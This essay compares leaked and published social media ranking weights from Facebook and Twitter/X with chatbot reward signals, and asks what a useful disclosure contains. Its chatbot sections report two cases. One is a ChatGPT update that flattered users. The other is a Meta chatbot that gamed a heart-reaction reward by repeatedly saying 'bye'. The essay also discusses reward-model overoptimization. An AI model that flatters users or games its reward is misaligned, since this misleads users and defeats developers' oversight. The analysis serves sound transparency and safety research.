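# What the disclosure of social media ranking signals teaches about making chatbot reward signals public

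## Ranking weights, reward signals and the four questions to ask of a disclosure

Social media companies use ranking algorithms to order the posts each user sees. These algorithms use signals, which are things the company records or predicts about a user's response to a post, such as a like, a reply, the seconds spent on a video, or an answer to a survey. Chatbot companies collect signals too, most visibly through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer, and some have used those signals to train their chatbots. In both cases, someone at the company chooses which signals to use and how much weight to give each one.

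Outsiders know something about those choices for three large feeds. An employee leaked Facebook's internal documents in 2021, Twitter (now X) published code from 2023 onwards, and YouTube has described its system. Anyone who has to write or judge a similar disclosure about a chatbot can learn from what outsiders could and could not verify in each case.

### How platforms rank a feed

In Facebook (2021), the company's engineers describe what happens when a user opens the app. The system first gathers the posts the user could see, on average more than a thousand a day. A small, fast model cuts these to about 500. Larger neural networks, which make up the ranking model, then estimate how likely the user is to respond to each post in each of several ways. The system multiplies every estimate by an engagement weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. A last pass adds variety,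 so that the user does not see a long run of videos.

The central step is a single line of arithmetic:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of response, and each w is the weight on that response. Weights can be negative. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a predicted block or report lowers a post's score in the code that X released in 2026.

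Take an invented feed with two posts and two signals, where a like has a weight of 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 10 | Score if a reply weighs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| A quarrel about parking | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

The quarrel ranks above the photo with the heavier reply weight and below it with the lighter one. The order flips at a reply weight of 5, although the posts and the user stay the same. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so multiplying both by a hundred would not change the order. A weight alone also doesn't determine how much an action contributes to a post's score. In the first case, a reply weighs ten times as much as a like, but replies supply only a third of the photo's score because this user seldom replies to photos. Facebook's engineers considered this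 an advantage of the formula, since an action that a person rarely takes automatically has little effect on that person's feed.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. It reports that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of this kind, but that the full algorithm often has hundreds more terms, or weights that change with context. Facebook's version of the formula allows the weights to differ between viewers. A published table with one number per signal may therefore be a simplification.

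### How developers post-train a chatbot

A language model learns to predict text before post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI described its post-training method in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post it wrote after withdrawing a ChatGPT update that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

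Those scores are the reward signals. OpenAI says that in choosing them it considers, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The company wrote that which signals it uses, and how much weight it gives each one, shape how the trained model behaves.

Training generates too many answers for people to rate them all, so developers train a reward model to predict the ratings. Annotators typically mark the better of two answers, and the reward model learns scores that fit their choices. The usual formula puts the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g is A's score minus B's. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73 per cent and a gap of 3 means 95 per cent. Because the formula uses only the gap, the scores have no natural zero.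 Developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting point, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as standard.

A user-feedback signal comes from the product's users instead of annotators. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe using such a signal at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could leave a heart emoji, called a "Love Reaction", on an answer, and did so on about one message in a thousand. The team trained a reward model to predict those hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and the predicted hearts 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version.

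This formula resembles the feed formula, but its weights act only during training. A feed's weights act every time a user loads the page, so an engineer who changes one in the evening changes what people see the next morning. When a user puts a question to the chatbot, the reward weights are no longer applied, and their effect is spread through the model's billions of parameters. Unlike probabilities, the scores from different reward models need not share a scale, so a weight of 0.3 cannot be read as 30 per cent of the influence.

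### Why a signal is only a stand-in

Companies use likes as a stand-in for goals that are harder to measure. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that a platform may want contented users who come back next year, but has no good way to connect that aim with the choice of one post at one moment. Engagement can be measured immediately for every post. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) describes the gap with a mathematical model of ranking, which separates the value a user would put on a post after reflection from three other things that affect the predictions: the user's bias towards reacting to that post in a particular way, random noise, and the author's efforts to provoke the reaction.

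Surveys get closer to what users think on reflection, but few users fill them in. YouTube therefore has to rely largely on predicted answers to measure "valued watchtime", the time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars. At a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, one platform reported that its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the answers people gave.

A rough proxy for quality can work well enough until someone optimises for it. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, usually stated in Marilyn Strathern's words: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They come from her 1997 paper on audit in British universities, cited in FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example, in which a chatbot has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives the first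 two 49 per cent of the time each, and their true quality is 0.9 and 0.6. It gives the third, of quality 0.4, 2 per cent of the time, but the reward model overrates one of that answer's superficial features. The three answers receive rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Of the two answers the chatbot normally gives, the better one gets the higher reward, so a check on ordinary output would find nothing wrong. Training for the highest reward, however, moves the chatbot towards the third answer, which has the lowest quality.

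Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models. When they selected answers by the smaller models' scores, the gold score rose and then fell. When they sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest score from a smaller model, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d measures the distance from the original chatbot and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance the gain is gone, and beyond it the gold score is lower than the original chatbot's.

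How far a developer can safely optimise against a reward model depends on how much feedback trained it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift from the original model. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 40 per cent. Their experiments, like Gao's, used a model in place of human judges. Still, the result suggests that a disclosure giving only a signal's name and weight omits important information about how much data trained the reward model and how hard the developer optimised against it.

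In the Meta experiment, Han and colleagues gave three versions of the chatbot to randomly chosen groups of real users, with at least a million prompts for each version. A weight of 0.1 on predicted hearts raised the rate of actual hearts by 9.7 per cent, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28 per cent, from about 10 hearts per 10,000 messages to about 13. The average score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4 per cent at the lower weight and 16 per cent at the higher. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.0 per cent at the lower weight and 2.8 per cent at the higher. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to earn one. The most heavily optimised version sometimes said it turn after turn to users who had given no sign of leaving. The team reports visible "reward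 hacking", the exploitation of a flaw in the reward, only for that version, although the share of answers with "bye" had already nearly tripled at the lower weight.

### Leaks, published code and company descriptions

Outsiders have learned about weights by three routes, and each gives a different kind of evidence.

A leak can reveal what a company would never have chosen to publish. Narayanan used the papers that the whistleblower Frances Haugen took out of Facebook, together with the company's public descriptions, to piece together a ranking formula with numerical weights and some of the staff's reasons for changing them. But leaked papers only cover the period up to a certain date. Few of these came from after the first half of 2020, and he could not say whether Facebook had made any major change to the weights since.

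Published code lets skilled readers see how a system's parts fit together, but it may lack the parts that matter most. When Twitter released its code on 31 March 2023, Narayanan pointed out in a commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute that it did not include the engagement weights. Twitter adjusted them too often to keep them in the code, so it had to publish them separately. Twitter also withheld the trained models and the data behind them to protect users' privacy, so nobody outside the company could run the system and see what it would recommend.

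Another kind of disclosure is the company's own description. The Facebook engineers' account prints the formula with a letter in place of every weight. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* gives the same sequence of steps for a general reader, without the formula. Such texts explain the order of operations and sometimes the purpose, but a reader cannot calculate anything from them, and the company decides what to leave out. They can, however, cover matters that code never would, such as why a company released an update. OpenAI disclosed that some of its expert testers had felt the flattering update was slightly off, and that it released the update anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

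### The four questions

Whatever the route, a reader can put the same four questions to a disclosure:

1. Which signals does the company use?
2. How much does each one count?
3. Is the disclosed system the one that is running?
4. What effect does it have on users?

A good answer to one of them can sit beside no answer at all to the next.

For the signals, the evidence is a complete list with definitions. The list needs to be complete because much of its value is in showing which signals a company doesn't use. From Twitter's 2023 weights, Narayanan could infer that the company apparently didn't use "dwell", the time a user pauses over a post; X's 2026 code includes it as a signal. The list also has to cover every point at which a signal influences the product. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a platform can "maximise" something: as a goal for the whole company, as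 a team's target over six to twelve months, as a measure in the one- or two-week experiments that inform a launch decision, and as a term in the ranking formula. Similarly, a chatbot developer could truthfully deny training on thumbs ratings and still use them to choose each new model. OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a reward signal in its April 2025 update, and it also looks at them in the A/B tests it runs before a release, in which randomly chosen users get different versions.

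How much a signal counts depends on its weight and its scale. In a feed, scale is the typical size of the prediction that the weight multiplies, as the parking quarrel shows. A better measure is to rank the same posts with and without the signal and count how many change places. The equivalent for a chatbot is to train versions that differ only in one weight, as the Meta team did. This costs far more than re-sorting a list, and only someone with access to the developer's training system can do it.

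Answering the third question requires at least dates, version numbers and a log of changes. Twitter had already changed its published file of weights once by the time Narayanan wrote about it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training, so an account of "how ChatGPT is trained" that names no version may describe a model no longer in use. An outsider also needs to run the disclosed system and compare its output with what users receive, or rely on an auditor who has seen both.

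Effects are the hardest to read from a disclosure, because they cannot be calculated from the weights. Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan explained that this did not mean two to four times the readers. The true figure could be lower or higher, and only Twitter could know it, if it had run the experiment. Evidence of effects means randomised comparisons, with the measures and the duration stated, since a longer test can reverse the result. Facebook kept one group of users on a feed with fewer quality terms in its formula, and Cunningham and colleagues report that these users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

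Some effects of a reward signal appear where nobody thought to measure them. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" conversational style. That style accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, though, the mentions grew almost as fast, in relative terms, in answers where the style was switched off and the reward did not apply. OpenAI's staff had access to the signal, its weight and the training data, and still took months to find the cause. To answer the fourth question for a chatbot, a developer therefore has to measure the finished model's behaviour across all its uses, including those where the reward did not apply.

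## Reading leaked weights: Facebook

The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories from Frances Haugen's documents in September 2021. Her lawyers also gave redacted copies to Congress, and a consortium of 17 news organisations obtained those and ran its own stories in October. The collection, which journalists called the Facebook Papers, contains more than 1,300 documents, including research reports, proposals, presentations and conversations between employees. Several concern "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, a metric that Facebook adopted around the start of 2018 to decide which posts to rank highly in the feed.

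Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced the change publicly in *Bringing People Closer Together*. He told users that the feed would favour posts that start conversations, and posts from friends and family over those from publishers. He named reactions, comments and shares as signals and warned publishers that they might lose traffic, but he gave no weights. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

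Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in the company's training videos and memos. Staff feared that users would eventually leave, because likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017 and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years.

### Points for a meaningful interaction

Facebook chose the weights in little more than a month. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a report for CNN, Metz describes an internal note of 21 December 2017 on how the team did it. The company based the weights partly on a survey that asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also drew on experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many further posts people would write.

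In their 2021 public account, Facebook's engineers said surveys guide how much each prediction counts. The leaked note supports that but also shows a weakness in the survey. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the note doesn't mention asking people about the posts or comments themselves. A user could tell Facebook that comments mattered more than likes, but apparently had no way to add that some comments were abusive.

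These were the values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare with no text added | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 or 30 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare also counted as significant if it included a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were: 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group, 0.3 if they were strangers.

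The press accounts agree on every line of the table except the RSVP. Metz puts it at 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz put it at 30 and give 5 points to a "reply to an invite".

Suppose a post about a closed footbridge gets 12 likes, 4 angry reactions, 2 plain reshares and 3 comments of a sentence or two. It scores 12 + 20 + 10 + 90 = 132 points. If all the responses come from friends, and friends have a multiplier of 1 (neither account gives the figure), the total stays at 132. It would be 66 if they came from members of the same group, and about 40 if they came from strangers. The three comments supply more than two thirds of the points, and the four angry reactions add more than the twelve likes. Under the launch definition, a long enough comment calling the author an idiot earned the same 30 points as an offer to help repair the bridge.

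That calculation counts responses a post has already received, but the feed ranks posts by predicted responses. In Narayanan's reconstruction for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the points are the weights on those predictions, and Facebook adjusts the sum for how close the viewer is to the poster. Suppose a viewer has a 10 per cent chance of liking the footbridge post, a 2 per cent chance of reacting with an emoji, a 1 per cent chance of resharing it without text, and a 1 per cent chance of writing a long comment. The score is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.55, with more than half coming from the unlikely long comment. If the poster is a stranger, the score falls to 0.165.

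Narayanan found the closeness multiplier odd because a ranking model trained on people's behaviour should already have learned who prefers friends to brands, which would make the multiplier unnecessary. He concluded that Facebook had added it by hand to favour friends and family, even if that reduced short-term engagement.

### The angry reaction, from five points to zero

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions alongside the like in 2016, according to *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* (Cho, 2022). *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), the *Washington Post*'s story on the leaked documents, gives the fullest history of the reactions' weights.

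| Date | Weight of "angry" | Weight of other reactions | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | None reported |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 | None reported |
| September or October 2020 | 0 | "Love" and "sad" 2 | Less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence; activity unchanged |

The last date is uncertain because Merrill and Oremus place the cut in September, while Metz found an internal post from 15 September that gave the planned date as about 1 October.

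Facebook originally gave emoji reactions more weight than likes because it reasoned that picking an emoji takes an extra step and so shows a stronger response. It also tended to put high weights on new features that it wanted people to use. In 2017 it told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes", but in the documents the ratio was five to one.

In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality civic news, misinformation about politics and health, toxic political content and anti-vaccine posts. Their research also described political figures as "weaponizing" the reaction. The correlation has at least two possible explanations. People who write false and hostile posts may be trying to anger their audience, or readers may use the emoji to object to the posts. Zuckerberg had told a user that the angry reaction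 was a way to show dislike. The ranking formula counted the reaction the same way in either case, so a reader who used it to object to a post raised the predicted value of similar posts.

In July 2019, staff circulated a proposal to cut the value of several reactions to that of a like or to nothing. Facebook dropped the worldwide version at the last minute. One employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out", meaning that the company preferred not to judge between emotions. Others had argued that anger is a basic human emotion, and that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on posts that provoke it. The idea came back later that year and failed again. In 2020, further research seems to have settled the matter by showing that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, from friends and strangers alike.

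Appearances also influenced the choice of weight. Metz quotes a July 2020 document showing that the team had asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

The reported effect of the final cut is the leak's best evidence about what a weight does. If the account is right, Facebook removed a signal, and users saw harmful material less often and stayed as active as before. But Merrill and Oremus don't say how large these effects were, how long the test ran, or which measure of activity stayed flat. In the same round of changes, Facebook also raised "love" and "sad" relative to "angry" and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and which people had used to game the feed. Merrill and Oremus attribute the improvement to the change in the angry reaction alone, without making clear whether the experiment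 separated that change from the others.

Angry reactions were so small a signal that Facebook could plausibly stop counting them without losing much activity. A 2020 document counted 63 billion likes a week, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million angry ones. At the old weight of 5, the angry reactions would have added about 2.1 billion points, against 55 billion for "love" and 63 billion for likes, which is under 2 per cent of the three together. But angry reactions clustered on particular kinds of post, where their share could be far higher.

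### Warnings inside the company, and its defence

Employees saw the risk early. In a screenshot reproduced by Nieman Lab (2021), a staff member playing "devil's advocate" asks whether the fivefold weight will bring more controversial than agreeable content into the feed. The future tense suggests that the employee asked this before the weight took effect or very soon after. A colleague replied "It's possible" to a related warning about spam, abuse and clickbait.

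More warnings followed the launch of the new metric. In the summer of 2018 Facebook surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things white people are "guilty of saying" that had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising it or arguing about race. According to an internal Facebook memo from November 2018, BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and sites.

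Political parties complained as well. Hagey and Horwitz quote an internal report from April 2019 in which one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Parties in Spain told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

These accounts come from people with something to gain. Peretti's business depended on Facebook traffic, and a party that campaigns nastily has a reason to blame the algorithm. Constella Intelligence, an outside risk-protection firm, counted a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on public pages about Spanish politics, but it measured the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. The clashes are an obvious alternative cause. The internal memos are stronger evidence because the employees who wrote them had the company's data and little reason to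 exaggerate its faults to their own managers.

The staff were worried partly about reshares. Researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among them. They traced part of the problem to "downstream MSI", a term in the ranking that raised a post if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share it. Facebook removed the term for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020, after tests in which false content spread less without it.

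Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed to go further. In an April 2020 memo, she reported Zuckerberg's answer: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Any fix therefore had to be judged by the same metric that had helped divisive posts. Angry arguments produce comments, so a change that reduced them would tend to lower MSI, which would count against launching it. Someone who knew only the ranking formula would not have known that Facebook also used MSI to make launch decisions.

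Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering responsible for ranking, argued that people will exploit any optimisation, so the company employed staff to find and limit the damage. A spokeswoman told Metz that the metric was no "sea change", since the feed had already used likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had tested it three times on some users before launch.

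The documents partly support the company. One memo found that people considered content from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and a November 2019 research note called the metric "beneficial for most metrics" through 2018. The tests before launch are a weaker defence than they sound. Eckles (2021) testified to a Senate subcommittee, in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, that the effects of ranking are hard to measure even with a company's own data, because people adapt to the ranking. An A/B test that gives the new ranking to a small group of users cannot show what publishers and political parties will write once everyone has it, because they have little reason to change their posts during the test and both groups' feeds draw on the same pool of posts.

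### Why the points table is not the ranking system

Fortune (2021) summarized Facebook's formula as "Five is greater than one", meaning that an anger emoji counted five times as much as a like, so posts that made people angry reached more feeds. This was a fair description of one line of the table as it stood in 2017, but a poor description of how Facebook ranked posts.

The table leaves out most of what goes into the ranking. Facebook has said that its software can take more than 10,000 "signals" into account. Here the word covers not just a user's response but anything that helps predict one, such as who is tagged in a photo or how often the viewer has commented on that person's posts. The points in the table apply only to the predictions that the ranking model makes from those signals. The table still matters because it records a decision that people made. Eckles testified that managers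 at platforms typically think less about the signals used as inputs than about trade-offs between goals, and that they often make those trade-offs by changing the weights on predictions.

The press accounts also differ over what the points were for. Hagey and Horwitz describe them as a system for measuring the change's success, and Metz describes them as the weights of a metric, while Merrill and Oremus write of weights inside the ranking algorithm. These need not be the same numbers. Eckles explained that a platform may use A/B tests to choose the ranking weights that most improve a metric, and his example was maximising a measure of "meaningful social interaction" subject to a constraint on revenue. Such a company could count a reaction as five likes in its metric and use a different ratio to rank its feed. Narayanan's reconstruction uses one set of weights, and he offers it only as his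 best understanding.

Facebook's ranking must have used terms missing from the table, a different scale or both. A probability is never more than 1, so a post would score at most 131 points even if the viewer were certain to do everything in the table. According to the documents, the average post scored a few hundred, and a data scientist discovered in 2019 that a few posts scored as high as a billion. One missing term was a weight on live video, which could go as high as 600 and which Facebook capped at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

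When Facebook's systems classified a post as harmful, they could cut its score in half, which was usually enough to bury it. But a post with a billion points still had far more after this cut than a post with a few hundred, so the worst of the harmful posts stayed at the top. Anyone who knew the points and the size of the penalty, but not that scores had no upper limit, would have concluded that the penalty worked.

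Treating the table as the whole system led to other mistakes. The Cato Institute objected that "love" had carried the same weight as "angry" and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often, so it must have promoted far more posts. This correctly rebuts the idea that Facebook gave anger a special bonus, but it doesn't rebut the finding that angry reactions clustered on harmful posts. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, combined reaction weights from September 2020 with reshare and comment weights from January 2018 in one description of "the algorithm". It dated most of the numbers and warned that they might be out of date, but a reader who added them up would be using a formula that Facebook may never have run.

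### Checking the documents themselves

Readers can now consult the leaked documents themselves as well as the newspaper reports. *FBarchive*, from The Journalist's Resource, describes a searchable collection at Harvard that has been open since 18 October 2023 to anyone who registers for a free account. It holds about 20,000 images and more than 800 documents, and includes a glossary of company jargon. The names of ordinary employees have been removed.

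The news site Gizmodo published a smaller set between April 2022 and June 2023, after a panel of outside experts had reviewed it for privacy and security. According to the change log in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, the batches total about 180 documents. Anyone checking the history of the angry reaction can start with two memos in the set on changes to the metric in 2020, and a third announcing a launch that used "p(anger)", apparently the predicted probability of an angry reaction, to reduce that reaction's influence on ranking.

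*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, omits the first and third of the five numbered notes explaining the metric because they contained sensitive information about the company. No title on Gizmodo's list identifies the December 2017 note that the point values come from, so the documents on that list may not settle whether an RSVP was worth 15 points or 30.

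A larger disagreement is over time spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz, relying on tests from August 2018, report that it fell after the change, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz, relying on the November 2019 note, reports that time spent looking at the feed rose. Both may be right, since they cover different periods and the feed is only one part of the platform. Anyone citing either as the effect of the metric would do well to check the original first.

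Several people also chose what the public would see. Haugen selected the documents, and her lawyers used them in at least eight complaints to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. One complaint accused Zuckerberg of misleading investors about this metric, Gizmodo Australia reported. Documents gathered to support a legal claim may well be genuine and still over-represent failures. Haugen then gave them to selected reporters so that the reporters could withhold anything dangerous, and much of the material went unreported, according to New America's *Meta's Missteps*. There was some protection against error, because the news consortium agreed on a common publication date partly to give Facebook time to respond, as The Columbian's *Just what are the Facebook Papers anyway* explains.

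All this limits how far the leak can answer the four questions. On the signals, it can show that Facebook used a reaction or a reshare, but it can hardly show that Facebook did not use some other signal. A signal may be missing only because nobody wrote about it in a note that Haugen copied.

The leak reveals more about the weights than a published table would, including the old values, the rejected alternatives and the arguments for each. It also lets outsiders check public statements such as "a little more than likes". No voluntary release by Facebook, Twitter or YouTube has included all of this. OpenAI mentioned its testers' doubts in its account of the update that made its chatbot flatter users, but it gave no weights.

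The leak contains results from Facebook's own experiments on the effects of its ranking, which outsiders could not have run. Most readers saw each result only as a sentence or two in a newspaper, without the sample, the duration or the size of the effect. Even the full documents would cover only the experiments that Facebook chose to run and Haugen chose to copy.

The leak's weakest evidence concerns whether Facebook was still using the disclosed system. When the *Post* published its story on 26 October 2021, the five-point weight in its headline was three years out of date, and the angry reaction had counted for nothing for about a year. The article reported this further down, but Fortune still wrote that same day, in the present tense, that the emoji "is" five times more potent than a like. The evidence for the current value was a Facebook spokesperson's statement. Dani Lever told Merrill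 and Oremus that the weight was still zero. Facebook did not reply when they also asked about the weight on live video.

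## Checking published code against the running feed: Twitter and X

The Facebook documents gave the least evidence on whether the company still ranked posts the way they described. Published code could give better evidence, because a company can update it whenever the live system changes. On 31 March 2023, Twitter first published code for its "For You" feed, the one users see when they open the app. The company became X that summer and has released code several times since.

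Reports about these releases use the word "weights" both for engagement weights, which staff can change by hand, and for a trained model's parameters, the large set of numbers it learns from data. X has at times published the engagement weights, but it has never published the parameters of the ranking model it actually uses.

| Release | Engagement weights | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Published in a separate file | Withheld |
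| September 2025 | 30 settings, all 0.0 by default | Withheld |
| January 2026 (rewritten system) | Withheld "for security reasons" | Withheld |
| May 2026 | Withheld | Small demonstration model only |
| August 2026 | Published | Production model withheld |

### The 2023 code and its readers

In its announcement, Twitter called itself the town square of the internet and said this gave it a responsibility to be transparent. It withheld the code that recommends advertisements, along with code that it thought would endanger users or help people manipulate the platform. Elon Musk, the owner, promised more in a post quoted by Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who later audited the code. He wrote that anyone interested could now "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

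Twitter published the engagement weights in a README, an explanatory text file, in a second repository. The formula gave 0.5 to a like, 1 to a retweet, 13.5 to a reply, 75 to a reply that the post's author then engaged with, and −369 to a report. In his commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan called this formula the most important thing Twitter had revealed and the first of its kind from a major platform.

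Even this short list was easy to get wrong. Messing wrote in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (2023) that a reply was worth 27 retweets, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) repeated the figure. By the numbers above, a reply is worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets. Messing may have confused likes with retweets, or may have used an earlier version of the file, which Twitter changed within days.

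Readers made worse mistakes with the code itself. Some early readers reported that Twitter was hiding posts about Ukraine, but Messing found that the lines in question belonged to Spaces, the company's live audio product. Others announced that they had found the ranking parameters, but these were settings for a search tool. A large codebase contains many suggestive names, and it is hard to tell which product uses each one.

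Some discoveries about the code held up. It labelled posts by whether the author was Musk, a prominent Democrat or a prominent Republican, and counted how often the feed served them. Messing reports that the counts for Musk went to Twitter's experiment platform, which the company had used, at least in the past, to decide whether to release changes. If it still did, an engineer's decision to launch a change could depend on how it affected the owner's posts, even though the ranking formula had no term for him. Twitter soon deleted the counting code from the public repository, but outsiders could not tell whether the company had stopped counting.

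Both critics doubted that code was the right thing to ask for. Narayanan argued that engagement ranking follows a well-known template, so most of the code mainly interests engineers. The choice of signals and the definition of engagement matter more, and a company can publish those without any code. He added that data shapes such a system more than the algorithm does, since models trained on the same data by different methods usually behave more alike than models trained by the same method on different data. Messing pointed out that Twitter had just raised the price of research access to its data to about $500,000 a year, so few researchers could afford to observe what the system did, even though they could now read part of its code.

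### From thirty zeros to a demonstration model

Musk said in March 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. By Bekavac and Mayer's count, the public repository then received two substantive updates in two and a half years, in July 2023 and September 2025. X published the second as a single commit that added 65,319 lines, so outsiders could not tell when it had made any of the individual changes.

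The September 2025 code had places for 30 engagement weights and set every one to 0.0. With those values every post would score zero and the feed would have no order, so X must have supplied other numbers when the system ran. The code limits the range of each weight. Three weights, including the one on reports, can't be positive, and five weights on dwell time can't be negative. The remaining 22 can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so a reader cannot tell whether X rewards or penalises those responses.

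Those five settings are also relevant to the use of dwell time. In 2023, Narayanan welcomed its apparent absence from the formula. Two years later, the code included a way to use it, but nothing showed whether X had turned it on.

X published a rewritten system in a new repository on 20 January 2026. Ten days earlier, PPC Land reported, Musk had promised a release every four weeks with notes for developers, but the next major one came on 15 May. The January release left out the engagement weights, and according to Engadget, X said only that this was "for security reasons".

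John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the release "redacted". He told Engadget that such releases create a pretence of transparency, because people assume someone could use them for oversight, but nobody can. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social platforms, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased regardless of the code around it.

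Both the 2023 formula and the new one multiply weights by predicted probabilities, though Lazzaroni wrongly said that the older system ranked posts by their actual numbers of likes and replies. The model making the predictions changed, and Lazzaroni identified the new one as Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI. The 2023 system drew on hundreds of features that engineers had designed by hand. *X just open-sourced its algorithm*, by helloai, quotes the new README as saying that X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature". The code became shorter and easier to read, but more of what decides a post's rank had moved into parameters that X did not publish. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, found Grok's part in the ranking unclear even though xAI had published the code of an early Grok model.

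Musk defended the company by saying that the public could at least watch it struggle to improve a "dumb" algorithm, and that no other social media company allowed this. Engadget agreed that X was the only major network to publish such code. The comparison with competitors is fair, but it doesn't show whether the published part is enough to check anything.

In May X added a model that people could run. According to an AI-assisted analysis with the same title as helloai's, *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), it was a 3-gigabyte file containing a two-layer network that represents each item as a list of 256 numbers. An engineer could use it to see data pass through the system and check that the code works, but its rankings would not show what X's own model would have chosen. The engagement weights were still missing, helloai noted.

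### The weights return

On 13 August 2026, X published its engagement weights and much of the code that filters posts. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting a TechCrunch report, puts the codebase at 10 to 15 times its previous size. Antipov (2026), in the Russian report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), judged the release far more substantial than the earlier ones.

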